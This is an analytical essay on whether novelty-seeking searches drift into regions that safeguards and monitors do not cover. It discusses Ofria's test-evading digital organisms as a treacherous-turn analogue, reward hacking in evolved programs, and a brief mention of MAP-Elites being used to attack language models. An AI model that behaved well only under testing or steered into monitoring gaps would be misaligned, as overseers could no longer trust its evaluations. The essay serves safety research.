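# Why optimizing for novel strategies drifts toward unmonitored territory

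## The claim and an example from digital evolution

Many computer searches generate candidate designs or strategies, score them, and build the next round from those that scored well. In some of these searches, the score depends on how much a candidate differs from earlier ones. In games, markets and attacks on computer systems, a strategy can also win because nobody has prepared for it. The people who run or police such processes rely on rules, tests and monitors to keep the results acceptable, and they usually write these with known behavior in mind. Some researchers therefore suspect that pressure toward new strategies is also pressure toward areas where these safeguards do not work. Digital evolution, the study of programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete inside a computer, provides a relevant early case.

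### Ofria's experiment

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018), a collection of first-hand stories from the field, describes an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria on how organisms cope with high mutation rates. His digital organisms could succeed in two ways. They could perform computational tasks, which made their code run faster and so let them replicate faster, or they could become robust, so that mutations harmed them less. Ofria wanted to study robustness while holding replication speed constant. At every mutation, the system paused and measured how fast the new organism copied itself in an isolated test. It deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and left the others in the population.

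Replication rates stayed flat for a while, as Ofria intended, then began to climb. He eventually noticed that he had been giving every mutant the same inputs in the test environment, and that some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. The system kept these organisms because they appeared not to replicate in the test. Back in the population, with ordinary inputs, they replicated at their improved rate.

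Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution that the organisms met in their normal environment, which took away the cue. This helped, but the rates kept rising. Organisms now performed the tasks that made them faster only some of the time, at random, and one that performed a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test. If an organism performs the task with probability p, and has one occasion to do so in the test and one afterwards, the chance that it survives the test and then gains the extra speed is (1 − p) × p. This is zero for an organism that always or never performs the task, and highest, at one quarter, when p is one half. The real odds were probably better, because the system ran the test only when a mutation occurred, and a survivor could keep benefiting until the next one.

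Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each lineage and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. This probably worked because he was now measuring the rates he wanted to hold constant in the environment where they mattered, rather than in a separate one, so an organism could not replicate slowly during the measurement and quickly the rest of the time.

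Muehlhauser (2021), in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, traces these events to the research behind a 2001 paper on evolution at high mutation rates. He considers them a real instance of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well during testing and shows its undesired properties afterward. The comparison fits the organisms that halted on the fixed inputs. It fits the later ones less well, because they did not detect the test and were as likely to perform the task inside it as outside. None of the organisms planned their behavior, which resulted entirely from copying and deletion.

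### Coverage and drift

The behavior space of a search is the set of all behaviors it could produce, described by chosen features so that any two can be compared. For Ofria's organisms, the replication rates on the test inputs and in the population would be enough. A safeguard is any rule, test, filter, monitor or supervisor meant to detect or prevent harmful behavior. Here it was the isolated test, and the only harm at stake was to Ofria's data. The coverage of a safeguard is the part of behavior space in which its verdicts are correct.

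The original test worked for organisms that replicated as fast in the test as outside it, but it was useless for those that replicated slowly in the test and fast outside. This gap existed from the start of the experiment, though presumably few or no organisms fell into it at first. Drift is an increase, as the search proceeds, in the share of its behaviors that fall into such a gap. In this experiment, the visible sign of drift was the rise in replication rates.

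Nobody rewarded novelty in this experiment. The organisms benefited from replicating fast, and the trick of halting on the test inputs spread because it protected fast replicators. An old trick with the same effect would have spread for the same reason. The experiment is therefore not direct evidence about searches for novelty, but it does provide a baseline by showing that ordinary selection against a fixed test can produce drift by itself. Anyone who attributes drift in another system to novelty needs to show that plain optimization would have produced less.

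It is also a single anecdote, not a controlled study. Lehman and colleagues don't report the number of runs or a replication rate for it. They put out a call for anecdotes, received 90 and chose the 32 they liked best, so the collection shows that such cases occur in many laboratories but not how often. Experiments in which the test worked as intended would not have been included.

### A weak and a strong form of the claim

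The suspicion about novelty comes in two strengths, and people often defend the modest one and then draw conclusions from the ambitious one.

The weak form of the claim, that a search for novelty will sometimes leave the covered region, is hard to deny. If a safeguard has gaps that the search can reach, a search that keeps trying unfamiliar things will eventually land in one. A search that chose behaviors at random would too. The weak claim is therefore a good reason to check the results of a search, but not a reason to think that novelty is especially dangerous.

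The strong form holds that selection makes such exits increasingly likely as the search goes on, and that the search concentrates on the gaps. If u(t) is the share of behaviors produced at stage t that fall in the uncovered region, the weak claim requires only that u(t) be above zero at some point. The strong claim requires u(t) to keep rising, and to exceed the level that even spreading would give. If a safeguard covers 90 percent of the space within reach, and a search begins in the covered part and then spreads out evenly, the search's uncovered share rises from zero to 10 percent and stays there. This drift has a limit, and a supervisor could plan for it. Concentration would mean that half or nearly all of the search's behaviors end up in the uncovered tenth.

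Novel strategies will concentrate in monitoring gaps only if something makes those gaps more rewarding than other unexplored places. In Ofria's experiment, the safeguard did this by deleting the organisms it detected as fast, so the only fast organisms left to multiply were the ones it failed to detect. A novelty score has no obvious equivalent. It rewards a behavior for being different, and escaping a monitor adds nothing unless the monitor removes or penalizes what it catches. Much of the disagreement about the strong claim is over whether real searches for novelty meet that condition, which is an empirical question.

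It also matters whether the safeguard stays fixed once the search begins or people update it as new behaviors appear. Ofria updated his twice. His random inputs closed one gap but left another open, and lineage tracking then closed that one. This is at least some evidence that drift of this kind can end.

### New, uncovered and harmful

Other stories that Lehman and colleagues collected show that a strategy can be new without being unmonitored, and unmonitored without being dangerous. People arguing about this subject tend to assume that each property implies the next.

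In one experiment, digital organisms had to follow a trail of nutrients. They could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best of them to take one step too many and incur a small penalty. Instead, one run produced an organism that counted its steps and stopped exactly at the end. The existing scoring rule still worked for this unforeseen behavior, because it rewarded progress along the trail and penalized steps off it. In a similar case, researchers searched for a simulated six-legged robot's fastest gait at every combination of foot contact, including one in which no foot touched the ground. They thought that combination was impossible, but the search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

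A search can also exploit an old gap. An evolutionary algorithm playing the Atari game Q\*bert learned to lure an enemy off the platform and jump with it, because the game awarded points for the enemy and did not count the player's own death as a lost life. The trick was new to the algorithm, but it turned out that some people already knew about the bug. Novelty is always relative to something, whether an observer's expectations or an archive (the stored record of earlier behaviors against which a search compares new ones).

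Whether a behavior is harmful is a separate question from whether a safeguard covers it. Coverage is a property of regions of behavior space more than of single acts. In an uncovered region, a safeguard passes harmless and harmful behavior alike, and is right about the harmless behavior only by luck. When Babak Hodjat tested a platform for evolving programs, it produced a solution that seemed to have too few rules to do its job. The team suspected an exploit, ran the solution on every possible case and found it correct. The program had used the order in which the system evaluated rules. In an experiment in automated program repair, by contrast, the score measured how closely a program's output matched target files. One evolved program deleted the files, and the scoring function then gave perfect marks to it and its peers. That behavior was unforeseen and unguarded, and it did damage, though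 on a small scale.

A study's count of novel behaviors is not a count of unmonitored ones, and neither count measures harm.

Three mechanisms might produce drift, and they need not occur together. First, a search that rewards difference may spread into behavior it has not yet visited, including behavior that nobody considered when writing the safeguards. The clearest case is novelty search, an algorithm that selects whatever differs most from earlier results. Second, a search with a different goal may replace a strategy that a safeguard blocks with a similar one. For example, when physicists patched a model of the forces between carbon atoms to rule out an impossible solution, the evolutionary search produced a different impossible one. Third, a strategy may succeed in competition because it is rare, which biologists call negative frequency-dependent selection. Ofria's organisms are an example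 of the second mechanism, so they don't directly support the idea that the other two also lead to unmonitored territory.

### Creativity and control

The worry in its present form goes back to *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020). The paper is about open-ended search, which aims to keep innovating instead of converging on one answer. Its central argument is that designers can control such a search only indirectly.

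They distinguish three things that a designer might hope would coincide. The ideal objective is what the designer wants, including safety. The explicit incentives are the pressures that drive the search. Agent incentives are what the resulting agents come to pursue, if they can learn. In ordinary directed search, the explicit incentive closely matches the ideal objective. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the explicit incentive is more of a guess about which creative forces will eventually produce something worthwhile. In their example, biological evolution, the explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce. Evolution produced human intelligence even though that incentive didn't specify intelligence. Humans in turn follow proxies such as hunger, which served their ancestors well but now contributes to obesity causing more deaths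 than starvation in rich countries.

The designer of such a system is therefore more like the regulator of an economy than the designer of a product. Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies trying to develop a technology. In one, scientists study what they like and share everything, including discoveries that would be better kept secret. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell each other, and progress suffers. They don't claim to know what balance between the two is best. Their evidence on steering is mixed. Breeders made foxes tame in about 30 generations, but the cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc and did nothing about the problem they were meant to solve. Besides research questions and a proposed benchmark, Ecoffet and colleagues offer "few confident recommendations".

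The argument about indirectness seems right, but it does not establish the strong claim. Weak control widens the range of places where a search may end up, but it does not by itself push the search toward the places where safeguards fail. The authors also think it may be desirable for agents to outgrow the incentives that produced them, much as people pursue justice or art at some cost to their reproductive success.

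Joel Lehman, one of the three authors, developed novelty search with Kenneth Stanley, and the two have long argued for the benefits of open-ended search. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) presented it as a neglected grand challenge for computer science. Stanley and Lehman now work on applying it to materials and medicine, according to a company profile, Lila Sciences' *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026). They argue that a search that only pursues a fixed goal gets stuck on mediocre solutions, and that finding better ones often depends on results that looked useless at the time. A member of their team recalls synthetic diamonds that a company had thrown out as substandard and that later proved to be the samples it needed. If discovery works this way, a safeguard that discards whatever looks odd will also discard some results that would have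 led to discoveries.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, go further and argue that no AI could surpass humans across the board without being open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can still learn from. They also concede that such systems are "increasingly unpredictable by design" and want safety research to proceed alongside. Jeff Clune, another author of the 2020 paper, has since co-founded a company that works on self-improving AI. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he still holds that open-ended algorithms carry risks of their own because they are creative and can surprise people. But he expects the benefits to outweigh the risks, thinks someone will build the technology anyway, and points out that the same algorithms can search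 for failures in other AI systems.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) give the most recent full statement of the worry in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They make the weak claim when they write that seeking diversity "can inadvertently drive exploration into unsafe or misaligned regions", and they allow that some of what such a system discovers will be benign. Elsewhere they come close to the strong claim, saying that improving any two of safety, speed and novelty necessarily worsens the third, so a system that generates new things faster must become less safe. They support this with argument and reported incidents, but they don't measure how the share of unsafe behavior changes as a search proceeds.

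## How a search for novelty spreads

Novelty search began as a remedy for a weakness of goal-directed search. A program that rewards each candidate for getting closer to a goal can run into a dead end, because the route to the goal sometimes leads away from it first. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call such problems deceptive and compare them to a finger trap, which a person can escape only by first pushing the fingers together. Novelty search leaves the goal out of the scoring and rewards candidates only for behaving differently from earlier ones.

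They illustrate the idea with a two-legged robot that cannot yet walk. A score for distance favors whichever robot falls the furthest, which is probably a poor start for learning to walk. A score for novelty favors falling in a new way, and once the search has tried the few ways of falling, a robot can do something new only by staying upright for a while. In their simulation of this task, robots produced by novelty search traveled an average of 4.04 meters in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 meters for robots selected for distance.

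### One generation, step by step

Novelty search runs inside an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. Each candidate has a genome, for example the connection weights of a small neural network that steers a robot. The program copies and mutates some genomes to produce new candidates, then runs each one and records its behavior descriptor, a short list of numbers such as the coordinates where the robot stopped. It scores the candidate's novelty by comparing this descriptor with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier candidates. The highest scorers become the parents of the next generation. The program also adds some candidates to the archive. In Lehman and Stanley's version, it adds those whose score exceeds a threshold.

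The novelty score of a candidate x is its average distance to its k nearest neighbors:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [d(x, μ₁) + d(x, μ₂) + … + d(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k recorded behaviors closest to x, d is the distance between two descriptors, and k is a fixed number that the experimenter chooses by trial and error.

Suppose k is 2 and the descriptor is the point where a robot stops. Three earlier robots stopped at (0, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −1). A new robot stops at (0, 1). Its two nearest neighbors are 1 and 2 units away, so it scores 1.5. Another stops at (4, 3), which is 4 units from (0, 3) and 5 from (0, 0), so it scores 4.5. The program keeps this second robot and records its position. If a later robot stops at the same point, its nearest neighbors are 0 and 4 units away, so it scores only 2. If the program records that robot's position too, the next robot to stop there scores 0.

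Lehman and Stanley actually used the squared distance, which would give the first two robots scores of 2.5 and 20.5 and so exaggerate the remote one's advantage. *Agent Spaces* (Raisbeck, Allen and Lee, 2021) points out that a squared distance is not a metric in the mathematical sense, although papers on novelty search usually treat it as one.

This calculation doesn't take safeguards into account, and the reward for stopping at (4, 3) shrinks as other robots stop there too. This pushes the search away from places it has already been. It also pushes the search away from behavior that safeguards cover, but only if the covered and explored regions happen to be much the same. The program can't aim for an empty region, because nobody knows in advance which mutation will lead there. It can only favor candidates that turn out to have landed in one.

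### Mazes with and without outer walls

The best-known test of novelty search is a simulated maze. A robot has a fixed time to get from a starting point to a goal. A small neural network steers it using six sensors that measure the distance to obstacles and four that detect the goal's direction. Lehman and Stanley evolved these networks with NEAT, an algorithm that starts with very simple networks and gradually adds connections. One version of the search rewarded robots for ending close to the goal. The other used the novelty score, with the robot's end point as the descriptor. All other settings were the same.

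In the harder of two mazes, dead ends came close to the goal, and a robot had to move well away from the goal to reach it. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs, taking about 35,000 robot trials on average. Objective-based search solved it in 3 of 40 runs, and a version that picked parents at random solved it in 4 of 40, so in this maze the distance to the goal guided the search no better than chance. In typical runs, the robots' stopping points were spread fairly evenly through the maze under novelty search but clustered in the dead ends under objective-based search.

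Lehman and Stanley then removed two of the outer walls, so that a robot could leave the maze and drive across the empty plane around it. Novelty search now solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. They explain that a robot outside can easily stop somewhere new by heading in a slightly different direction from its predecessors, without having learned anything about getting around walls. Inside a closed maze, a robot soon has to navigate around walls to reach unexplored places.

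A drop from 39 in 40 to 5 in 100 is far too large to be chance. We can only infer that the robots wandered outside, because Lehman and Stanley report how many runs succeeded but not where the robots in the other runs stopped. The experiment also gives little evidence about how novelty search compares with objective-based search in open space. Objective-based search solved the open maze in 2 of 100 runs, and the difference between 5 and 2 is not statistically significant. It had also been failing in the closed maze, for a different reason. And since the maze had no monitor, the experiment measured wasted effort rather than escape from supervision. Still, it suggests that the outer walls were a large part of what kept the search on relevant behavior.

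Another experiment in the same paper counts against the idea that large behavior spaces are the problem. Lehman and Stanley put the walls back and recorded the robot's position up to 200 times along its route, which made a descriptor of 400 numbers. This greatly increased the number of possible behaviors, and the search could have spent its time on variations of aimless wandering, but it solved the maze about as quickly as before. They credit NEAT, because erratic routes generally need complicated networks, which appear late in the search. The walls probably helped as well, since they still confined all the recorded positions. Novelty search may therefore have struggled in the open maze less because the space was large than because new behavior was easy to find.

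Other researchers worry more about the size of the behavior space. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014), in *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics*, cite several studies in which novelty search did badly in vast behavior spaces, or in ones with dimensions unrelated to the task. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2021), in *BR-NS*, note that with many dimensions, the nearest and furthest recorded behaviors tend to be almost equally far away. A score based on nearest neighbors then distinguishes poorly between crowded and empty regions.

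### Even coverage

If crowded regions score low and sparse ones high, the search should in time fill in its own gaps. Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) modeled this in *Novelty search* and tested the model on a standard experiment. They conclude that novelty search asymptotically behaves like uniform random search in behavior space. Novelty search has to reach this result indirectly, because the program can only mutate genomes, and the relation between genomes and behavior is too complicated to draw behaviors evenly from the space.

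This result counts against the strong claim about drift, because an even spread is the opposite of concentration. As Salehi and colleagues state, however, the result holds only if the behavior space is bounded. An infinite plane, for example, has no uniform distribution for the search to approach.

Bowman and Grindrod (2022), in *Desperately Searching for Something*, studied the search for novelty in a space without bounds. In their simplified model, the program picks a point at random from an archive of points in the plane, shifts it a little, and adds the result to the archive if it is more than half a unit from every point already there. The archive grows outward, but more and more slowly, because the program is increasingly likely to pick a point from the crowded interior rather than the edge. When they picked only from the most recent additions, the archive grew much faster but left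 holes behind. They see two hidden aims in any search for novelty, reaching far and leaving no gaps, and the two conflict.

In their model, coverage also gets thinner as dimensions are added. They drew a small ball around each stored point and estimated how much of a large surrounding ball these filled. The estimate was about 43 percent in two dimensions, 21 percent in three and half a percent in six. Real searches cannot step directly through behavior space as this model does, so the figures are only a rough guide. But in a space with many dimensions, a search could be spreading evenly and still have visited almost none of it.

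### Lineages that keep moving

The search as a whole ends up covering the space evenly. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues, 2020) examines what kind of candidate survives along the way, especially once the search has reached the edges of a bounded space and has no new territory left.

The researchers ran novelty search for 1,000 generations on a toy mathematical function, on the hard maze, and on a simulated robot arm that pushes a ball. To see how easily a candidate's descendants could move through behavior space, they made thousands of mutated copies of it, divided the space into a grid, and measured how many cells the copies reached and how evenly they were spread. Under novelty search, both measures rose and stayed high to the end. They stayed lower when selection was random, was aimed at a goal, or rewarded candidates for landing beyond the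 area already explored. That last rule pushed the population to the border of the space, then favored candidates whose offspring stayed there.

The search spreads because novelty wears off. A lineage that stays in one place scores lower as records accumulate around it, so the lineages that last are those whose offspring land elsewhere. Once every area has been visited, the search returns to those that have become relatively sparse. Consistent with this, surviving candidates were young and behaved very differently from their parents. Doncieux and colleagues also tested the explanation directly in the maze and the robot arm by restarting the population at random and freezing the set of behaviors used for comparison. With that set frozen, the advantage did not return.

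The effect is not universal. In earlier studies of two-legged walking and of mazes with narrow corridors, novelty search produced less adaptable lineages than goal-directed search did. Doncieux and colleagues think that most mutations in such tasks break the robot, so few offspring get from one novel area to another. Salehi and colleagues warn that if the archive is too small, the search can lose its record of where it has been and keep returning to the same areas. A small archive did no visible harm in the original maze, which novelty search solved in all 40 runs with only 250 archive entries.

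Selection for mobility favors candidates whose behavior changes a lot after small mutations. Reviewers commonly approve a candidate and then assume that slightly altered versions of it are fine too, and this selection makes that assumption less reliable. None of this steers the search toward monitoring gaps in particular.

### Keeping the best of every kind

Pure novelty search does not select for quality, but many engineers want designs that are both varied and good. Quality-diversity search keeps the best solution found in each of many regions of behavior space. Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced the standard algorithm, MAP-Elites, in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*.

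The user chooses a measure of performance and a few dimensions of interest, and divides those dimensions into a grid. In one example, performance is a robot's speed and the dimensions are its height and weight, so each cell represents one combination, such as tall and light. The program fills some cells with random designs. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, mutates its design, and measures the offspring's height, weight and speed. If the offspring belongs in an empty cell, it goes in, however slow it is. If the cell is already occupied, the program keeps the faster design and discards the other.

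A robot is therefore kept for its novelty only if it is the first in its cell, and any later robot must perform better than the one already there. The grid also limits how far the search can spread. Some cells stay empty, either because no possible robot has that height and weight or because the search never finds one. A person can see from the finished map which combinations the program has filled, which is harder with the scattered archive of a novelty search.

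Within each cell, however, MAP-Elites is an ordinary optimizer. If the performance measure rewards getting past a safeguard, the algorithm searches for the best way to do so in every cell, and researchers who use it to attack language models rely on this. In such cases the performance measure concentrates the search in monitoring gaps, and the grid only ensures that the gaps are of many kinds.

A map full of different behaviors can contain similar designs. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argue that good solutions have a lot in common, so the best solutions in all the map's cells probably lie in a small part of the space of genomes. If so, checking the designs themselves might cover more of the map than its variety suggests, depending on whether the shared features are related to the harm.

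### Curiosity as prediction error

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, has its own version of novelty search. Many of these methods measure novelty with a model trained on the agent's past experience, rather than by comparing finished behaviors with an archive. They give the agent extra reward wherever the model predicts badly, on the assumption that bad predictions mean unfamiliar territory.

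Predictions can also be bad because the outcome is random. An agent that earns a bonus for failing to predict what it will see next can collect it forever in front of a television showing static. This is called the noisy-TV problem, and *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports a real case from training agents on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The setup sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent standing next to a doorway could not tell whether one more step would take it through. The agent with the prediction bonus ended up going back and forth between two rooms and finished with an average score of 400.

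Their alternative, random network distillation, changes what the model has to predict. A neural network with fixed random weights turns each screen of the game into a list of numbers, f(s). A second network, f̂(s), learns to reproduce those numbers on the screens the agent has seen. The bonus is the squared difference between the two:

bonus(s) = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

The target depends only on the current screen, so what happens next no longer adds noise to it. With this bonus, the average score rose to 8,152, and the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Salehi and colleagues later applied the idea to novelty search, replacing the archive with a pair of networks that compare behavior descriptors.

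The bonus fades as the second network learns, which *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists as a serious weakness because the agent may stop exploring too early. The bonus is also hard to interpret. In count-based methods, it reflects how often the agent has been in a state. Here it is a distance between the outputs of two networks, and *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that even the rate at which it declines depends on the details of training. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the related idea of rewarding information gain, roughly how much the agent learns from an observation. An agent learns nothing from static, so it gets no reward for watching it. Burda and colleagues think measures of this kind take a lot of computation at scale.

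An agent stuck in front of static stays in one place, so the noise problem is, if anything, a reason to expect less spreading than the word "curiosity" suggests. But Burda and colleagues also observed that once their agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often settled into interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, slipped between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They tentatively suggest that the bonus stays high because dangerous situations are hard to get into and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

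This is the closest thing in the early literature to a novelty reward that favors danger itself. A hazard that an agent has mostly avoided stays unfamiliar, so the bonus for approaching it stays high. Burda and colleagues observed this in video game agents but did not report how often it happened. They also let the curiosity bonus continue past "game over" because they did not want the agent to become too cautious, so an agent with no more points in reach had little to lose by dying.

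### What the descriptor leaves out

Novelty search spreads only along the dimensions that its descriptor records. In the maze, the archive would treat two robots that stopped at the same point as duplicates, even if one had driven around an obstacle and the other through it. Doncieux and colleagues give an example of a bad descriptor, the direction the robot faces at the end. With that descriptor, a robot spinning on the spot could produce every possible behavior without exploring the maze.

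Lehman and Stanley measured how much the choice of descriptor matters. They first divided the closed maze into a grid and treated all stopping points in the same square as identical. Novelty search solved the maze consistently even with only four squares. They then used distance to the goal as the descriptor, so points equally far from the goal counted as the same even if they were on opposite sides of the maze. The search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs, because merging distant points hid the intermediate positions it needed.

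The scale of a descriptor matters too. Suppose a robot's speed can range from 1 to 100. A search that spreads evenly over speed will put about 9 percent of its robots below 10. If the designer records the logarithm of speed instead, the same algorithm will put half of them there. If a monitor works badly at low speeds, the choice of scale changes how often the search produces robots that the monitor misses.

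So the designer partly chooses where the search goes. Raisbeck and colleagues count this against novelty search as a general method, since the diversity it achieves depends on the designer's beliefs. For safety, it looks more like an advantage, because a designer who leaves a hazardous dimension out of the descriptor removes the reward for exploring it.

Behavior can still change along an unrecorded dimension by chance, even when the search gets no reward for it, and it will change there whenever that helps a candidate reach something the descriptor does record. Burda and colleagues saw a harmless case of this when they trained agents on curiosity alone, with no reward for points. The agents' scores still rose for a time, because they had to pick up keys to open the doors to new rooms. In the same way, a search that gets credit only for reaching new places may acquire whatever it needs to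 get there, and the archive won't record it.

One could respond by recording more of each agent's behavior. Gomes and colleagues list the descriptors used in earlier robotics studies, and most are short, such as the final position of a robot or the balls it was collecting, the height, mass and number of joints of a virtual creature, or the number and length of passes in robot soccer. They worry that choices like these build the experimenter's guesses into the search. Generic descriptors avoid this by logging everything an agent senses and does, but they create enormous behavior spaces and are mostly unintelligible to people. As a compromise, Gomes and colleagues derived descriptors automatically from a formal description of the task, and on three group tasks for simulated robots these did about as well as descriptors made by hand. But someone still has to write the formal description, and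 the descriptor will omit any hazard they leave out.

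## When new behavior is also uncovered behavior

How much a search for novelty drifts toward unmonitored strategies depends on how closely the strategies a safeguard covers match those already explored. A small numerical model is enough to work out the main possibilities.

### A system with 1,000 behaviors

Suppose a system has 1,000 possible behaviors. Its operators have seen 200 of them, and a novelty search picks from the other 800 with equal probability. A fixed safeguard correctly classifies 200 behaviors.

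If the 200 behaviors the system has already tried are the same 200 that the operators have seen, every new behavior is uncovered. The uncovered share of the system's behavior rises from zero, when it did only familiar things, to 100 percent. Once the search has tried the remaining 800 and begins to revisit everything evenly, the share settles at 80 percent, the same share that random picking would have produced from the start. The reward for novelty therefore adds 20 percentage points, and only while untried behavior remains. It adds much less in a larger space. With a million possible behaviors and the same 200 covered, random picking would already choose uncovered behavior 99.98 percent of the time.

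Now suppose the 200 covered behaviors are chosen at random, regardless of what the operators have seen. About 40 will be old and 160 new. The safeguard then fails on about 160 of the 200 old behaviors and 640 of the 800 new ones, which is 80 percent of each group. That is a poor safeguard, but it was just as poor before the search began, so there is no drift.

The outcome is different if the safeguard generalizes. Suppose its designers work from the 200 familiar behaviors, and it is right about all of these and 760 of the 800 new ones. It then covers 960 behaviors instead of 200. Only 5 percent of the new behaviors are uncovered, and a search that spreads evenly can't raise that share. This result requires broader coverage. A safeguard that covered only 200 behaviors would miss at least 600 of the new ones, or 75 percent, even if all 200 were new.

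Drift in this model is the safeguard's error rate on new behavior minus its error rate on old behavior. Let N be 1 for a new behavior and 0 for an old one, and let E be 1 where the safeguard is wrong and 0 where it is right. Then

P(E = 1 | N = 1) − P(E = 1 | N = 0) = Cov(N, E) / Var(N)

The left side is 100 percentage points for the safeguard that covers only old behavior, zero for the one with random coverage, and 5 for the one that generalizes. The right side is positive exactly when novelty and safeguard error are positively correlated. A safeguard's overall quality doesn't determine whether drift occurs, since the one with random coverage is wrong most of the time and produces no drift.

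### Why novelty and error tend to go together

Many monitors learn from records of past behavior. If a search starts with an archive built from the same records, the monitor will have plenty of examples where the archive is crowded and none where it is empty. Novelty and the monitor's error are then likely to be positively correlated, because both increase with distance from the same data.

The two records can also differ. Most novelty searches begin with an empty archive, so their first discoveries may be new to the archive but already common in the years of logs used to train a monitor. The correlation would then be weak at first and strengthen as the search ran out of common behaviors. The archive and the monitor may also use different features. An archive that records where a robot stops may count a behavior as new even if the robot's way of moving appears thousands of times in the monitor's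 logs.

Engineers sometimes treat novelty as a sign of trouble. Random network distillation was used to reward game-playing agents for reaching screens that a trained network predicted badly, and it is now also used to warn of possible failures. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) trained such a network on a robot's successful runs. A high prediction error means the robot is in an unfamiliar situation and may be about to fail.

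The same number can serve as the target of a search and as a warning of failure, which supports the idea that novelty and error go together. But a search for high values of this number would also set off the alarm. An alarm that responds to everything unfamiliar will mostly err by flagging harmless behavior. Such behavior is also uncovered, because it is misclassified, but no harm goes undetected.

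### Many features at once

A geometric argument suggests that safeguards leave large gaps when behavior has many features. Suppose a safeguard works only if a behavior is within the familiar range on all of 20 independent features, and that this range covers 90 percent of the possibilities for each feature. The safeguard then covers 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, of all possible combinations. Someone who checked one feature at a time would find 90 percent coverage on each and could easily overlook that most combinations are uncovered.

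This calculation is weak because it assumes independence, and real behaviors don't fill the space their features define. Salehi and colleagues tested their version of novelty search on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, describing each run by the robot's position at 16 moments, or 32 numbers. The same calculation would put coverage at 0.9³², or about 3 percent. But the robot can't jump across the maze between those moments, and the walls rule out many other routes, so the great majority of these combinations can never occur. A safeguard that covers very little of the space might therefore still cover most of what the robot can do.

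The argument also assumes that one unfamiliar feature is enough to make the safeguard fail, which is true of only some safeguards. It shows how large the gap in coverage is, but not whether the search moves toward it.

Salehi and colleagues note that most behavior spaces in the literature have fewer than eight dimensions. With seven, the calculation gives a much less alarming 48 percent coverage. This is only slightly reassuring, because a safeguard may depend on features that the search doesn't record.

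### Surprise that an observer can learn from

The most developed argument that safety checks must eventually fail starts from a definition of open-endedness by Hughes and colleagues. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be designs, programs or strategies for a game. An observer who has seen the first t of them tries to predict a later one, number T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's expected error. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

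- Novelty: for every t and every T after t, there is a still later artifact T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

The novelty condition means that if an observer stops watching at time t, every artifact will be followed by one that is harder for them to predict. Learnability means that seeing more of the sequence always helps the observer predict later artifacts. Television static, which can trap a curious agent, fails the novelty condition because it stops getting more surprising once the observer has learned that it is random. A television that someone keeps switching to unrelated random channels fails the learnability condition because past channels don't help predict the next one.

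Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a machine that designs aircraft. A mouse could not learn from the designs and an alien expert would not find them new, but a student of aerospace engineering would find them both new and understandable. It also depends on the time scale. AdA, an agent trained on a huge range of tasks in a simulated world, showed new abilities for about a month before the novelty leveled off. An argument that assumes endless novelty may not apply to such systems.

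Sheth and colleagues add harm to this picture. Let h(A) be the harm an artifact does, and let Mₜ be what the observer knows at time t. The estimated risk of a future artifact is

Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ]

and the artifact is acceptably safe if this is no greater than a threshold ε. Safety certification fails, in their terms, if there are times t < t′ < t* with

Rₜ(A at t′) ≤ ε and Rₜ(A at t*) > ε.

They conclude that a developer cannot establish safety with a single check at deployment, because artifacts that looked safe may provide little evidence about the risks of later ones.

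The conclusion is reasonable, but the formula doesn't quite express it. The same observer estimates both risks at time t, so that observer already considers the later artifact too dangerous and can refuse to certify it. The more worrying case is an artifact that looked safe at time t but that a better-informed observer later finds dangerous. The formula would express this case if the second estimate used the later observer's knowledge, so that Rₜ(A at t*) ≤ ε but Rₜ*(A at t*) > ε.

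Open-endedness does not imply either kind of failure. The definition constrains prediction error but not h. A system that composed ever more surprising chess problems could satisfy both conditions forever without doing any harm. Sheth and colleagues concede that novelty and learnability alone do not imply their parallel formula for alignment with human values. The same is true of their formula for safety. Inferring harm from surprise also requires assuming that some surprising artifacts are harmful and that the observer will misjudge them.

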